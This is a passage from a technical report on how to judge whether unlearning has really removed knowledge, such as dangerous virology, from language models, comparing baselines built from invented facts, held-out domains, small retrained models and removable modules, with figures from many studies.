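A model can score above zero on facts it has never seen. Llama's word overlap was 0.36 before it was trained on anything about the authors. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 9B answered more than 63 percent of TOFU's multiple-choice questions correctly without any training on the authors. The wording often reveals the answer. For example, one question asks how Carmen Montenegro uses her Chilean background, and one of the wrong options is about the Italian Renaissance. The paper deletes every question that a model could answer this way.

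### References that fail the test

In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) used nonsense facts, each linking a made-up subject to a made-up object, which are much harder to guess. They trained nine small models from five families, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, using five seeds for each, which gave 45 combinations of model and seed. In each combination, the original model learned four facts it would later have to forget and four it would have to keep, mixed with Wikipedia text. The reference model went through the same training without the four facts to be forgotten.

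The design includes facts the model must keep because otherwise a developer could unlearn perfectly by going back to the model from before the training. Going back raised the error on those facts to 6.6 nats, compared with 2.4 for the reference model.

Yang and Yeung then produced 820 unlearned models, using four or five methods at several strengths. Researchers often judge such models by how closely their predictions match the reference's on the phrasings used in training. Yang and Yeung took the models that looked adequate on that measure and tested them on new phrasings of the same facts. On average, the error on the forget facts was 2.82 nats lower than for facts a model has never learned (confidence interval 2.48 to 3.16), which makes the right answer about 17 times as likely. Kaleem's unlearned models instead made the right answers far too unlikely.

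The methods failed in different ways. Some, such as gradient ascent, train the model on particular phrasings, and 77 to 87 percent of the models they produced still reproduced the facts when the wording changed. Others edit the parameters more directly, for example by subtracting the change caused by training on the facts to be forgotten. These methods removed those facts in every phrasing but damaged the facts the model was supposed to keep.

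Yang and Yeung counted unlearning as successful only if the model met three requirements. It had to show no sign of remembering the forget facts when they were rephrased. Its error on the retained facts could be at most 0.5 nats. Finally, after they taught it the forget facts again, its predictions on other material had to be within 0.5 nats of the original model's, because lasting damage from the unlearning would still make them differ.

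Only 3 of the 820 models met all three requirements. Yang and Yeung put the retrained references through the same tests, and the references met the limit on retained facts in 11 of the 45 combinations, the round-trip limit in 7, and all three requirements in one. The original models, which had been trained on the retained facts, met the limit on those facts in only 4. Their typical error on those facts was 1.2 nats, because small models don't memorise nonsense facts any better than that after so little training. The limits were nearly impossible to meet, so the low pass rate can't be used to judge the unlearning methods.

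Yang and Yeung then measured everything relative to the reference, using the variation between repeated training runs as the tolerance. For one combination in each family, they trained the reference three times and compared the errors on individual facts. Ninety percent of the differences were below 0.82 nats in the steadiest family and below 2.92 in the noisiest, Qwen. With these tolerances, 38 of the 820 models passed. Most of these apparent successes (29) were Qwen models, because a noisier reference makes the test more lenient. When Yang and Yeung applied the 0.82 tolerance to every family, only 4 models passed.

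### Facts that no model ever learned

The requirement about remembering the forget facts did not use the reference. Yang and Yeung invented 16 more facts of the same kind and never taught them to any model. They call these never-learned probes. (A probe here is a test fact, not a classifier like the ones Kaleem used.) For each fact, forgotten or never learned, they calculated

change in error = unlearned model's error − starting model's error

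The starting model is the one from before any of the facts were taught. Subtracting its error corrects for some answers being easier to guess than others. Comparing the forget facts with the never-learned facts in the same unlearned model corrects for general damage, which should raise the error on both. If the unlearned model's error is 1 nat above the starting model's on never-learned facts but 2 nats below it on the forget facts, the model has almost certainly kept some of what it learned about the forget facts.

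A rank test checks whether the changes are lower for the forget facts than for the never-learned ones. With only four never-learned facts, the test could not have rejected any model, however much it remembered. With 16, it rejected 498 of the 820 unlearned models. On phrasings that Yang and Yeung had kept for a final check, it rejected the original model in all 45 combinations and accepted the reference in 44.

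Passing the test doesn't show that a model matches one that never learned the facts. Of the 322 unlearned models that passed, only 28 percent were reliably within 0.93 nats (the typical replication noise) of the never-learned level. Some of the others had presumably forgotten too much, since the test checks only for errors that are too low.

Someone can also make a model pass deliberately. Yang and Yeung took the original model and lowered the score of every correct answer to the forget questions by a fixed amount, leaving all the knowledge in place. In 12 of the 45 combinations, the reduction happened to bring the model's error close enough to the reference's to pass every test that didn't involve further training, though a relearning test would show that the knowledge was still there.

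### Facts that a model can guess

Never-learned facts are a useful baseline only if they are as hard to guess as the forget facts, and on TOFU they were harder. Yang and Yeung tested Phi-1.5, for which a retrained reference model already existed. The reference's error on the forget answers was only about 0.5 to 2 nats, although it had not been trained on the fictional authors in the forget set, because it could infer much of each answer from the style of the others. On newly written questions that no model had been trained on, the error was about 8 nats. No sensible unlearning method could raise the error on the forget answers that high, so the rank test rejected all 16 unlearned models in each of three runs and would have rejected a perfectly unlearned one too. Extra authors written to TOFU's own recipe might work better, since a model could partly guess their answers as well.

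Yang and Yeung prove that the difficulty is general. Two developers could get identical results on every test that is possible without a reference, even though one developer's retain data imply the forgotten facts and the other's don't. A model retrained on the first developer's retain data would have a low error on those facts, while one retrained on the second's would have a high error. A rule that uses only the test results must give both developers the same target, so it will be wrong for at least one of them.

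An evaluator can at least find out which situation they are in. What matters is how much the forget data added to the model's knowledge:

headroom = reference's error on the forget facts − original model's error on them

When no reference model is available, Yang and Yeung replace the first term with the starting model's error when supporting evidence is placed just before the question. If the evidence makes the answer easy, the retain data would probably have done so too, and the headroom is small. When they varied how much of each fact followed from the retain data, the estimate ranked the cases almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.97. It was off by 1.7 nats on average, so an evaluator can use it as a warning that facts are guessable, but not as the baseline. The method also requires a starting model that never learned the facts, which usually doesn't exist for virology.

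### How dangerous knowledge differs

A model reads about a well-known pathogen thousands of times, in many kinds of document and throughout its training. It can also infer some facts about the pathogen from what it knows of other subjects. Invented facts are usually few and unconnected, and the model learns them last. Each of these differences affects how hard the knowledge is to remove.

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) studied how the frequency of a fact in training data affects unlearning. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, showing them one group ten times as often as the rest. They then tried to make the models forget where some of the people worked by training only on questions about their employers. In the smallest model, accuracy on those questions fell below 20 percent for both frequent and rare biographies.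 But when the model had to complete a biography instead, it retained about 20 points more accuracy on the frequent ones. In larger models, the training was better at suppressing answers to questions while leaving the biographies intact, although the largest model had only 210 million parameters. They found a similar effect of frequency with real facts, such as capital cities, in a 7-billion-parameter model.

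The wording of the training text also matters. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) taught models the same invented facts in different ways. Their TOFU+ dataset uses TOFU's fictional authors, and Eval-DU+ uses 100 people from invented families. They scored unlearning by how much faster the facts to be forgotten disappeared than the facts to be retained. A score of 0.5 means both disappeared at the same rate.

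The score was generally around 0.6 or higher when each training text contained one fact, in several paraphrases. It fell to about 0.5 in nearly every case when paragraphs mixed facts to forget with facts to keep, which made unlearning almost useless. The score improved when each fact had its own sentence, or when the developer wanted to forget the whole paragraph. Paraphrasing only the forget facts made them harder to remove, while paraphrasing everything made unlearning work better overall. A virology paper resembles the mixed paragraphs because it explains ordinary cell biology and dangerous details in the same sentences. A method that does well on TOFU's separate questions could therefore fail on virology. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned existing models and leave open whether the same holds for knowledge from a model's original training.

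Some evidence suggests that knowledge a model learned in fine-tuning is easier to remove than knowledge from its original training. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, compared real faces and landmarks, which two image-and-text models could already identify, with invented ones that the researchers had taught by fine-tuning. With the same unlearning settings, the models lost most of the invented knowledge in the first pass through the data and the real knowledge much more slowly. Chew and colleagues also argue mathematically that a developer can remove fine-tuned knowledge without other damage by returning to the earlier parameters, whereas removing knowledge from the original training must, under their assumptions, damage something else. The first claim does not hold for all fine-tuning, because returning to the earlier parameters also removes anything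 worth keeping that the model learned in the same fine-tuning, as it did in Yang and Yeung's experiment.

Researchers can avoid the timing problem by adding invented facts to a model's original training data. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hubble* with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They trained a twin of each model on the same data without the additions, which included made-up biographies. They chose at random whether each text would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The texts that appeared zero times are the right kind of never-learned facts to use as a baseline, because they differ from the others only by chance.

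In smaller runs, Wei and colleagues added the texts during only one quarter of training. Models trained on them only in the first quarter had forgotten them by the end, while models trained on them only in the last quarter retained more than models trained on them throughout. An invented fact added in a late round of fine-tuning is therefore a poor substitute for a fact that appears throughout training.

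Invented facts can also depend on one another. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a set of 400 family relationships among 100 invented people, with 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. A model that no longer stores the name of Reid's father can still deduce it if it stores the facts that Reed is Reid's full brother and that Richard is Reed's father. Deleting the fact properly means deleting enough of the others that it can't be deduced from what remains. This is closer to how a model might rebuild dangerous knowledge from a textbook, although 48 family rules are much simpler than biology.

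### False facts about real people

*RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2024) combines invented facts with real people. The researchers collected 1,051 facts about 50 famous individuals, and Llama-3 8B got 65.8 percent of them right. They then trained it on 3,000 passages containing false claims, such as Nelson Mandela being born in the United States, and tested whether unlearning methods could undo the damage. The reference is the model before this training.

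The table shows one version of the experiment, in which each passage also included four true facts about other subjects. The last three columns cover the facts that the model knew before the false passages and got wrong afterwards.

| Model | Accuracy | Correct again | Wrong in a new way | Still gives the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 65.8 | | | |
| After the false passages | 45.7 | | | |
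| Negative preference optimisation | 63.4 | 73 | 20 | 6 |
| KL divergence | 42.0 | 39 | 50 | 11 |
| Gradient ascent | 35.3 | 21 | 66 | 12 |

The KL divergence method pushes the model's predictions on the false passages away from what they were. If Rezaei and colleagues had counted only the false answers, gradient ascent, which removed 88 percent of them, would have looked almost as good as negative preference optimisation, which removed 94 percent. But gradient ascent replaced most of them with other wrong answers. The reference makes the difference obvious because its score is well above zero, so a model that forgets too much can score below it.

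The methods' success depended on how the false information was written. In another version, Rezaei and colleagues took Wikipedia passages and replaced common names with the names of five of the famous people. Accuracy on those five fell from 67 to 31 percent, and none of the methods raised it above 33 percent.

Negative preference optimisation did well in the first version, but badly on the invented professors in DUSK and in Kaleem's experiment. These experiments used different models and settings, but a good result on one set of invented facts is not enough to recommend a method for another set, let alone for virology. RESTOR also differs from a real removal because its forget data contradict what the model had learned, while dangerous documents mostly add to it.

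### Judging the stand-in

The reference model in an invented-fact experiment is an excellent donor for the invented facts by the standards for synthetic controls, because it differs from the original model only in the forget data. For a claim about virology, however, the evaluator must use results on one set of facts to predict results on another, and the two sets differ in frequency, wording, timing and how far a model can deduce them.

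To check the fit, an evaluator would test whether the two sets are equally hard for a model that has learned neither. TOFU's forget answers and the newly written questions failed this check by at least 6 nats. For virology, the check requires a model that never learned virology, and the evaluator doesn't have that retrained reference.

Invented facts are much better for placebo tests, because an evaluator can train several models that never saw them with little compute. The evaluator can also run the test on the original model, where it should always detect leftover knowledge. Such checks revealed both Yang and Yeung's impossible limits and the low p-values in the middle row of the TOFU table. An evaluator should apply a test to a dangerous capability only after the test has passed these checks.

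A developer could go further and follow Wei and colleagues by adding invented virology facts to the real model's training data. They would randomly choose which facts to include and which to hold back, and count the included ones as forget data. After unlearning, the model should respond to both groups in the same way. This would test the unlearning on the actual full-size model without a second training run. Failure would be strong evidence against the developer's claim, but success would be weaker evidence for it, because the real knowledge appears more often in the training data and is more entangled with ordinary biology. Success would provide no evidence if the unlearning had targeted the invented facts separately.

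Even a success with invented facts would leave the baseline for the real domain unknown. In the hypothetical pathogen test, the retrained reference scored 46 because of what it had learned from the retain data. If the evaluator had instead written 100 questions about imaginary pathogens with random properties, the same model would have scored about 25. With 25 as the baseline, a model that had really lost the knowledge would fail. The evaluator could try to invent pathogens that are as guessable as the real ones, but they would first need to know how many of the real questions a model can answer without the forget data, which is the number they were trying to estimate.

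## Held-out domains as the baseline

Real subjects avoid the main weakness of imaginary pathogens, because a model can partly guess facts about a real subject from what it knows about others. However, "held-out domain" can mean a harmless subject that researchers remove in place of the dangerous one, a subject the model never saw, or material related to the forget data but not included in it. Only a subject the model never saw can supply a baseline score directly.

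### Removing a harmless subject

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes an experiment that removed medicine from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small have too little knowledge of dangerous biology for anyone to measure its removal. Even the largest did poorly on medical tests after training on ordinary web text, so the researchers switched to web pages selected for educational value. They checked for collateral damage in biology, the subject closest to medicine that the models should keep.

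When the researchers filtered out individual medical words, the largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

To apply this to pathogens, an evaluator has to assume that a method that works on medicine will also work on them. The two subjects share a lot of biology, and the medical tests include some virology questions. But patients, doctors and journalists write about medicine constantly, while few people write about growing dangerous pathogens. A method that fails on medicine will probably fail on pathogens too, but success on medicine is weaker evidence that it will work on pathogens. The experiment also gives a baseline only for medicine.

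### Subjects the model never saw

No model has read about events that happened after its training data ended, so its responses to those events show what real ignorance looks like. The clearest cases are models trained only on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) measured how surprising short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were to a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The baseline therefore depends on which unseen events an evaluator picks, presumably because the world of 1935 still resembled the one in the model's training data.

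In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) asked several such models to recall events from before and after their cutoffs. An answer counted only if it gave the right year and some correct information not in the question. The table shows the percentage of events recalled.

| Model (cutoff) | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie (1930) | 34.5 | 0.0 |
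| TypewriterLM (1913) | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| GPT-1900 (1900) | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM (1875) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Talkie recalls a third of the earlier events and none of the later ones, so its failure on the later events is informative. TimeCapsuleLLM can't recall events from either period, so its failure on the later ones shows nothing. Similarly, an evaluator who finds that an unlearned model fails every pathogen question needs to test it on an equally hard subject that it should still know.

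This approach assumes a clean cutoff, which models often don't have. Luo and colleagues traced one model's knowledge of the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 to volumes of a long-running publication that the library had dated to the year the series began. A model's knowledge can also thin out before its cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840. Its surprisal starts rising before that date because the court chronicles in its training text end in 1820.

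A model can also work out things it never read. *KoAGE* (2026), a test of newly coined Korean words, notes that the meaning of some words can be guessed from their form. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 69 percent on words first recorded in 2020 to 26 percent on those from 2026. The model may have got that 26 percent right by inference, or because its training data was more recent than the stated cutoff.

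### Material next to the forget data

If a developer has removed virology, the model should also do worse on virology texts that the developer did not use for unlearning. Testing on such texts can expose a method that only blocks particular sentences. The test is valid only if the model learned the content of these texts only from the forget data. If the retain data include the same content, as with the facts that DUSK repeats in every document, even a perfect removal will leave it in place.

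*The Erasure Illusion* generates neighbouring texts automatically:

1. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the original model on the forget data.
2. They take a sentence from the forget data, let the model continue it, and rephrase the result several times. The rephrasing favours words that the fine-tuned copy finds likely. At the same time, an optimiser pushes the sentence's embedding (the numbers that represent it inside the model) away from those of the forget sentences.
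3. They keep the new sentence if it is fluent, if fine-tuning made it clearly more likely, and if it is far enough from the forget data. "Far enough" means 1.5 times the typical distance between a forget sentence and its 100 nearest neighbours.

The experiments covered a fantasy novel, a collection of toxic comments and the biology papers that accompany the WMDP questions. They used three models, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B, and two unlearning methods, negative preference optimisation and representation misdirection. They then compared the forget sentences with 100 neighbouring ones on seven metrics. One metric was the probability of the text, and three estimated whether the text had been in the training data. The other three used optimised prompts, partly reversed the unlearning, or read predictions from an earlier layer of the model.

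This gave 126 comparisons. The researchers called a comparison inconsistent if the two averages differed by more than half a standard deviation, which happened in 77 cases, or 61 percent.

| Forget data | Neighbouring text looks less forgotten | Looks more forgotten | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fantasy novel | 38 | 0 | 4 |
| Toxic comments | 15 | 2 | 25 |
| Biology papers | 15 | 7 | 20 |

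In 68 of the 126 comparisons (54 percent), scoring only the forget data would have made the removal look more complete than it did on the neighbouring text. This doesn't show that 68 removals failed, because the researchers had no retrained reference model. Such a model might also do better on the neighbouring sentences, since some of them are predictable from general knowledge.

The two sets of sentences may also have differed before any unlearning. One metric divides a sentence's probability score by how well a standard program can compress the sentence. On the biology papers, this metric made the neighbouring text look more forgotten in all six unlearned models, while most of the other metrics tended to show the opposite. A difference in writing style could explain this. The size of the gap also depends on the distance the researchers required. When they lowered that requirement from 1.5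 times the typical distance to 1, some of the differences almost disappeared.

The novel produced the most striking results, but the researchers had also trained the models on fan fiction, including stories based on that novel. A model retrained on everything but the novel would still have learned about its characters from those stories. The novel came out after Llama-3's training data ended, so the researchers could have made a reference model with little compute by fine-tuning a fresh copy of Llama-3 on everything else.

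In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested a range of distances. They drew 584 topics from the WMDP biology questions, found the 1,000 Wikipedia articles most similar to each, and had a language model write questions about them. For influenza B, the closest ten articles include influenza A, those ranked 250 to 500 include herd immunity, and those beyond 500 include lists of films.

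Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods. With all of them, accuracy fell most near the target and generally recovered with distance. But accuracy on even the closest articles fell much less than on the WMDP questions, so the methods may have suppressed particular wordings more than the subject. Part of that gap could come from the new questions. Option C is correct in 44 percent of them, so a model that always picks C scores well above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The study compared each unlearned model with the original, so its curves don't separate needless damage from the losses that a proper removal would cause.

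### Closeness and harm, measured against retraining

Separating the two requires a retrained model. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) used image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain. In their main experiment, they removed half of the couch pictures from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The table shows accuracy in percent. Influence unlearning estimates how the removed pictures shifted the model's parameters and reverses that shift.

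| Model | All retained pictures | Retained couches | Removed couches | New couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 99.9 | 99.7 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 68.6 | 31.0 |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6 | 74.6 | 70.6 | 32.0 |

Gradient ascent lowered the model's score by an average of only 1.3 points across all retained pictures, which hid a 33.1-point drop on the retained couches. Even with that drop, the model recognised the removed couches too well.

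Other measurements showed the same pattern. Dolgova and Stich sorted pictures by their similarity to the removed ones and found that the gap between the unlearned and retrained models was largest for the most similar pictures. When they removed all the 9s from a set of handwritten digits, the damage was greatest for the digits most like a 9.

They also derived the pattern mathematically for linear regression. Let x_f be the removed example and x_q a retained one, each represented as a list of numbers. Gradient ascent raises the squared error on x_q, relative to retraining, by approximately

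c · ⟨x_q, x_f⟩²

where ⟨x_q, x_f⟩ measures their similarity and c is the same for every retained example. Each step moves the parameters only in the direction of x_f, so it changes the prediction for x_q only as far as x_q points the same way. An example with a similarity of 0.8 suffers four times as much as one with 0.4.

Further training on the retain data may not repair the damage. Dolgova and Stich analysed a method that trains on random labels for the removed examples and correct labels for the retained ones. In their simplified setting, the resulting model can match a retrained model exactly on the retained examples and still be wrong on similar examples that were in neither set. An evaluator should therefore also test the model on similar examples that the developer did not use in unlearning.

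Their own method starts by training a small network on only the retained pictures most similar to the removed ones. That network recognised 47.9 percent of the removed couches, close to the reference's 47.4 percent. Networks trained on random or dissimilar pictures recognised almost none. This was a favourable case because half of the couches were still available for training, whereas removing virology is supposed to leave no virology behind. These results all come from image classifiers, although Rinberg and colleagues found similarly shaped curves for language models.

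### Near and distant domains as donors

A good donor resembles the treated unit and has not been affected by the treatment. A domain rarely meets both conditions.

Domains differ in difficulty, partly for reasons unrelated to their subject, such as how the questions are worded. When Luo and colleagues rewrote questions about everyday activities in the style of the 1800s, the score of a modern model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 66.2 to 54.0 percent, while TypewriterLM's rose from 36.2 to 40.0. Domains also differ in how much text covers them, so a model may have read thousands of passing mentions of one supposedly unseen subject and none of another. General knowledge also helps more in some domains than in others. It doesn't reveal last night's football score, but a model that knows ordinary biology can guess a good deal about a new respiratory virus, and more about some virus families than others.

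A close domain is similar in these respects, but spillover affects it. When Glarou and Jaggi filtered medicine out of the training data of their one-billion-parameter model, its prediction error on correct answers rose by 1.27 on medical questions, 0.44 on biology questions and 0.03 on general ones. They had not altered the finished model, so removing the data caused the loss in biology. When they then applied representation misdirection, the increase for biology grew to 1.13.

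Spillover can bias the baseline in either direction. The original model's score on a close domain is too high because it includes what the model learned from the forget data, while the unlearned model's score is too low because it includes the damage from unlearning. A distant domain avoids most of this bias, but a model's score on football results is a poor guide to how it would score on pathogens if it had never been trained on them.

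### One model, two verdicts

Suppose an unlearned model scores 57 on the invented pathogen test. The true baseline is 46, but the evaluator doesn't know that because they have no retrained reference. They write two more tests of 100 four-option questions each, one on football results and one on new findings about crop diseases, all from after the original model's cutoff. The original model scores 27 on football and 58 on crop diseases, and the evaluator accepts any score within five points of the baseline.

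The unlearned model fails if the baseline is football (accepted range 22 to 32) but passes if it is crop diseases (53 to 63). A model with the capability perfectly removed would score 46 and fail both tests.

The two domains disagree mainly because the crop-disease questions are much easier to guess. The evaluator can correct for this by matching on prior difficulty, meaning how well a model does on each test without having studied the subject. Suppose a small model that has studied none of the three subjects scores 40 on pathogens, 26 on football and 48 on crop diseases. The corrected baseline is

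held-out score + (small model's pathogen score − small model's held-out score)

Football: 27 + (40 − 26) = 41

Crop diseases: 58 + (40 − 48) = 50

The unlearned model now fails against both baselines, and a perfect removal would pass both.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) uses the same kind of subtraction to check whether a Polish model trained on text from before 1918 lacks knowledge of later terms. The model's prediction error was 3.13 bits per byte higher on modern terms than on old ones, but the modern terms might have been harder to predict. For a model trained on modern Polish, the error was 0.28 lower on the modern terms than on the old ones. The two models' gaps therefore differ by 3.41 bits per byte, and the difficulty of the terms can't explain this difference because both models were tested on the same text.

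In the pathogen example, the corrected baselines still miss the true value of 46. The crop-disease baseline is four points too high because the original model also learned something about plant viruses from the virology papers. The football baseline is five points too low because a large model gets more out of general biology than a small one, which helps it with pathogens but not football. Matching on difficulty removes neither error. It also adds noise, because each corrected baseline combines three scores. With 100 questions per test, chance would typically move the result by about eight points, so each test would need a thousand questions or more.

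The correction also depends on a model that has never studied virology, and the evaluator can afford only a small one.

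## Smaller retrained models as the baseline

An evaluator who lacks the budget to retrain a large reference model can usually retrain several small ones. A small model knows less than a large one about nearly everything, so the evaluator can't use its score directly as the baseline and has to estimate from it how a large retrained model would have scored.

### From small pairs to a large baseline

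The evaluator trains pairs of models at several small sizes. Each pair consists of an unfiltered model and a filtered one, which is its retrained reference. The difference between their forget-domain scores is the filtering gap at that size. The evaluator then extends the trend in the gap to the size of the developer's model and calculates

estimated baseline = original model's score − predicted filtering gap

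On the invented pathogen test, the original model scored 70. Suppose it has a trillion parameters, and that the gap is 3 points for the pair of models with 1 billion parameters each and 10 points for the pair with 10 billion each. If the gap keeps growing by 7 points with each tenfold increase in size, it reaches 10 + 7 + 7 = 24 points at a trillion. The estimated baseline is then 70 − 24 = 46, which matches the retrained reference's score.

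Training the 10-billion-parameter pair on 20 tokens per parameter would cost about $28,000 at the chip speed and price used earlier for *Deep Ignorance*. Training one frontier-scale reference model would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Chance can easily spoil the estimate, because the calculation amounts to

predicted gap = 3 × (gap at 10 billion) − 2 × (gap at 1 billion)

If the score of a single model has standard deviation *s* and all four models vary independently, the predicted gap has a standard deviation of √13 × √2 × *s*, or about 5.1 × *s*. Madaan and colleagues measured an *s* of 0.8 points on ARC-Challenge, which would give the predicted gap a standard deviation of about 4 points, so an error of 8 points (two standard deviations) is plausible. Training four pairs at each size would halve the standard deviation of the predicted gap.

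The −2 in the formula is a negative weight, which a synthetic control would not allow. The evaluator has to use one here because every model they can afford to retrain is smaller than the original.

### Two shortcuts that fail in opposite directions

Some evaluators will have only one pair of small models, so they will have no trend to extrapolate. Suppose they have the 10-billion-parameter pair, in which the unfiltered model scores 50 and the filtered model scores 40.

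They could assume the same 10-point gap for the large model, which gives a baseline of 70 − 10 = 60. With a tolerance of five points, any score from 55 to 65 passes. An unlearned model that scores 58 would pass, although it has kept half of the 24 points that the forget data added. The baseline is too high because the large model learned more from the virology papers than the small one did.

They could instead use the small filtered model's score as the baseline. The accepted range is then 35 to 45, and a perfect removal, which scores 46, fails. This baseline is too low because a large model can score higher than a small one from ordinary biology alone. It also gives the developer a reason to damage the model until its score falls into the range.

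If both the gap and the filtered models' scores grow with size, the true baseline lies between the two results. A range of 40 to 60 is too wide to confirm that the capability was removed, but an unlearned model that scores 66 has clearly failed.

### Whether small models respond to data as large ones do

The method assumes that a change in the training data affects small and large models in related ways. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this with ten training datasets. Six each came from a single source, such as Wikipedia, and data-selection algorithms produced the other four. They trained models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on each dataset, giving larger models proportionally more text. They then checked, on each of six test sets, whether the datasets that led to low prediction error in small models also did so in the largest models.

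The errors of models with 57 million parameters correlated strongly with those of the 760-million-parameter models, which had used 175 times as much computing power. The smallest models, with 40 million parameters and 1/370 of the computing power, still made errors that correlated well with the largest models' errors on four of the six test sets. They were much less reliable guides on SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage, and TriviaQA, which asks general-knowledge questions. TriviaQA is probably the closest of the six to a test of facts about pathogens, so the smallest models were less reliable on the kind of question an evaluator would need them for.

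A high correlation also doesn't mean that the effects are equally large. If every change of dataset moved the large models' error exactly twice as far as the small models', the correlation would be perfect, but an evaluator who used the small models' gap as an estimate for the large models would get half the correct size. Khaddaj and colleagues' results therefore support using small models to decide which of two filters removes more. To set a baseline, the evaluator also needs to know how the size of the effect changes with model size.

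### How the gap grows in language models

Two studies have measured this growth in language models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026), Rathi and Radford plotted the medical prediction error of their unfiltered models against the computing power used to train them. From this they estimated how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to match each filtered model's error. The slowdown is the filtered model's computing power divided by that amount. For the largest models, this gives the factors already mentioned, about 30 for filtering documents and more than 7,000 for filtering individual tokens.

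The slowdown increases with size because the filtered models improve more slowly on medical text. If C is computing power and both errors follow power laws, then

unfiltered error = A × C^(−α)

filtered error = B × C^(−β), with β smaller than α

Setting the two errors equal and solving for the slowdown gives

slowdown = (B ÷ A)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α)

If β were half of α, for example, every hundredfold increase in computing power would multiply the slowdown by ten.

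An evaluator needs to know how fast error falls as computing power increases to turn a slowdown into a baseline. A 7,000-fold slowdown sounds larger than the corresponding difference in error. If error fell by 10 percent with each tenfold increase in computing power, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean an error about 50 percent higher, and a 30-fold slowdown about 17 percent higher.

The difference between 30 and 7,000 also shows how much the result depends on how the forget data is defined. About 77 percent of documents contained medical tokens, but the document filter removed only 18 percent of documents, so many medical sentences remained. The small pairs therefore have to use the same filter as the written claim. They also have to apply it from the start, since Rathi and Radford found that filtering was about ten times less effective when it began 40 percent of the way through training.

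In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the range to 5 billion parameters. They trained models at seven sizes, starting from 50 million parameters, with about 20 tokens per parameter. The training data included a small amount of specialist text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the Lisp programming language. In these runs the filtered models kept virology and lost the other three subjects, so the trend is not evidence about virology.

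They also measured the compute ratio, which is the fraction of the unfiltered model's training it took to reach the filtered model's error. A ratio of 1 means that filtering made no difference. As model size increased, the ratio fell on the removed subjects and stayed roughly constant on general text and virology.

Roland and colleagues suggest the trend arises because most of what a small model learns from a nuclear physics paper is how English and scientific writing work, which it can also learn from other text. A larger model has already learned these general patterns, so more of what it gains from the paper is nuclear physics, which the filtered model has no other way to learn. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, so the trend at those sizes could be partly luck.

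The compute ratio has an advantage over a plain difference in error. Training reduces error quickly at first and slowly later, so the same difference can represent very different amounts of training at different sizes. An evaluator could extend the trend in the ratio instead, then convert the result back using the original model's training records. Suppose the predicted ratio is 0.4, the original model's final error is 2.00 nats, and its error fell in proportion to (training steps)^(−0.1). The estimated baseline is the error it had after 40 percent of its training:

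2.00 × 0.4^(−0.1) ≈ 2.19 nats

Compute ratios and slowdowns are not interchangeable, however, because Roland and colleagues compare a filtered model with a partly trained model of the same size, while Rathi and Radford compare one with smaller, fully trained models.

### A removable module as a full-size reference

Roland and colleagues' work was mainly about a training method called GRAM, which might make extrapolation unnecessary. GRAM adds a small module for each specialist subject to every layer of the model. Text on a subject always updates that subject's module, but updates the rest of the model only some of the time. Switching the module off after training gives a model that behaves much like one trained on filtered data, without a second training run. The two behaved similarly at every model size.

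A developer who trained this way could use the model with the virology module switched off as a full-size stand-in for the retrained reference. The stand-in would be imperfect, because in the experiments with real subject areas, the shared part of the model also trained on about half of the specialist text. The developer would also have to decide before training which domain to make removable.

GRAM may cope better than filtering when the developer can't identify all the forget data. Roland and colleagues withheld the subject labels from half of the training text of a 400-million-parameter model, and the filter treated the unlabelled specialist text as ordinary text. The compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85 for the filtered model and 0.60 for the GRAM model. A small reference model built with a filter that misses some of the forget data may therefore be more capable on the removed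 subjects than a GRAM model with its module switched off.

### Protein models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, published the figures needed to test an extrapolation. A protein language model predicts hidden amino acids in a protein sequence, much as a language model predicts words. The researchers trained filtered and unfiltered models at five sizes, each on about 315 billion tokens. The main filter removed all viral proteins, which were 0.9 percent of the sequences. A wider filter also removed non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, removing 4.8 percent of the sequences in total.

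The table shows how much worse the filtered models were on viral proteins. The third column covers a different task, ranking mutations by their effect, and gives the drop in correlation between the model's ranking and laboratory measurements.

| Parameters | Rise in prediction error (nats) | Drop in mutation correlation | Further rise in error with the wider filter (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | −0.001 | 0.0005 |
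| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.002 | 0.0007 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.019 | 0.012 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.068 | 0.036 |
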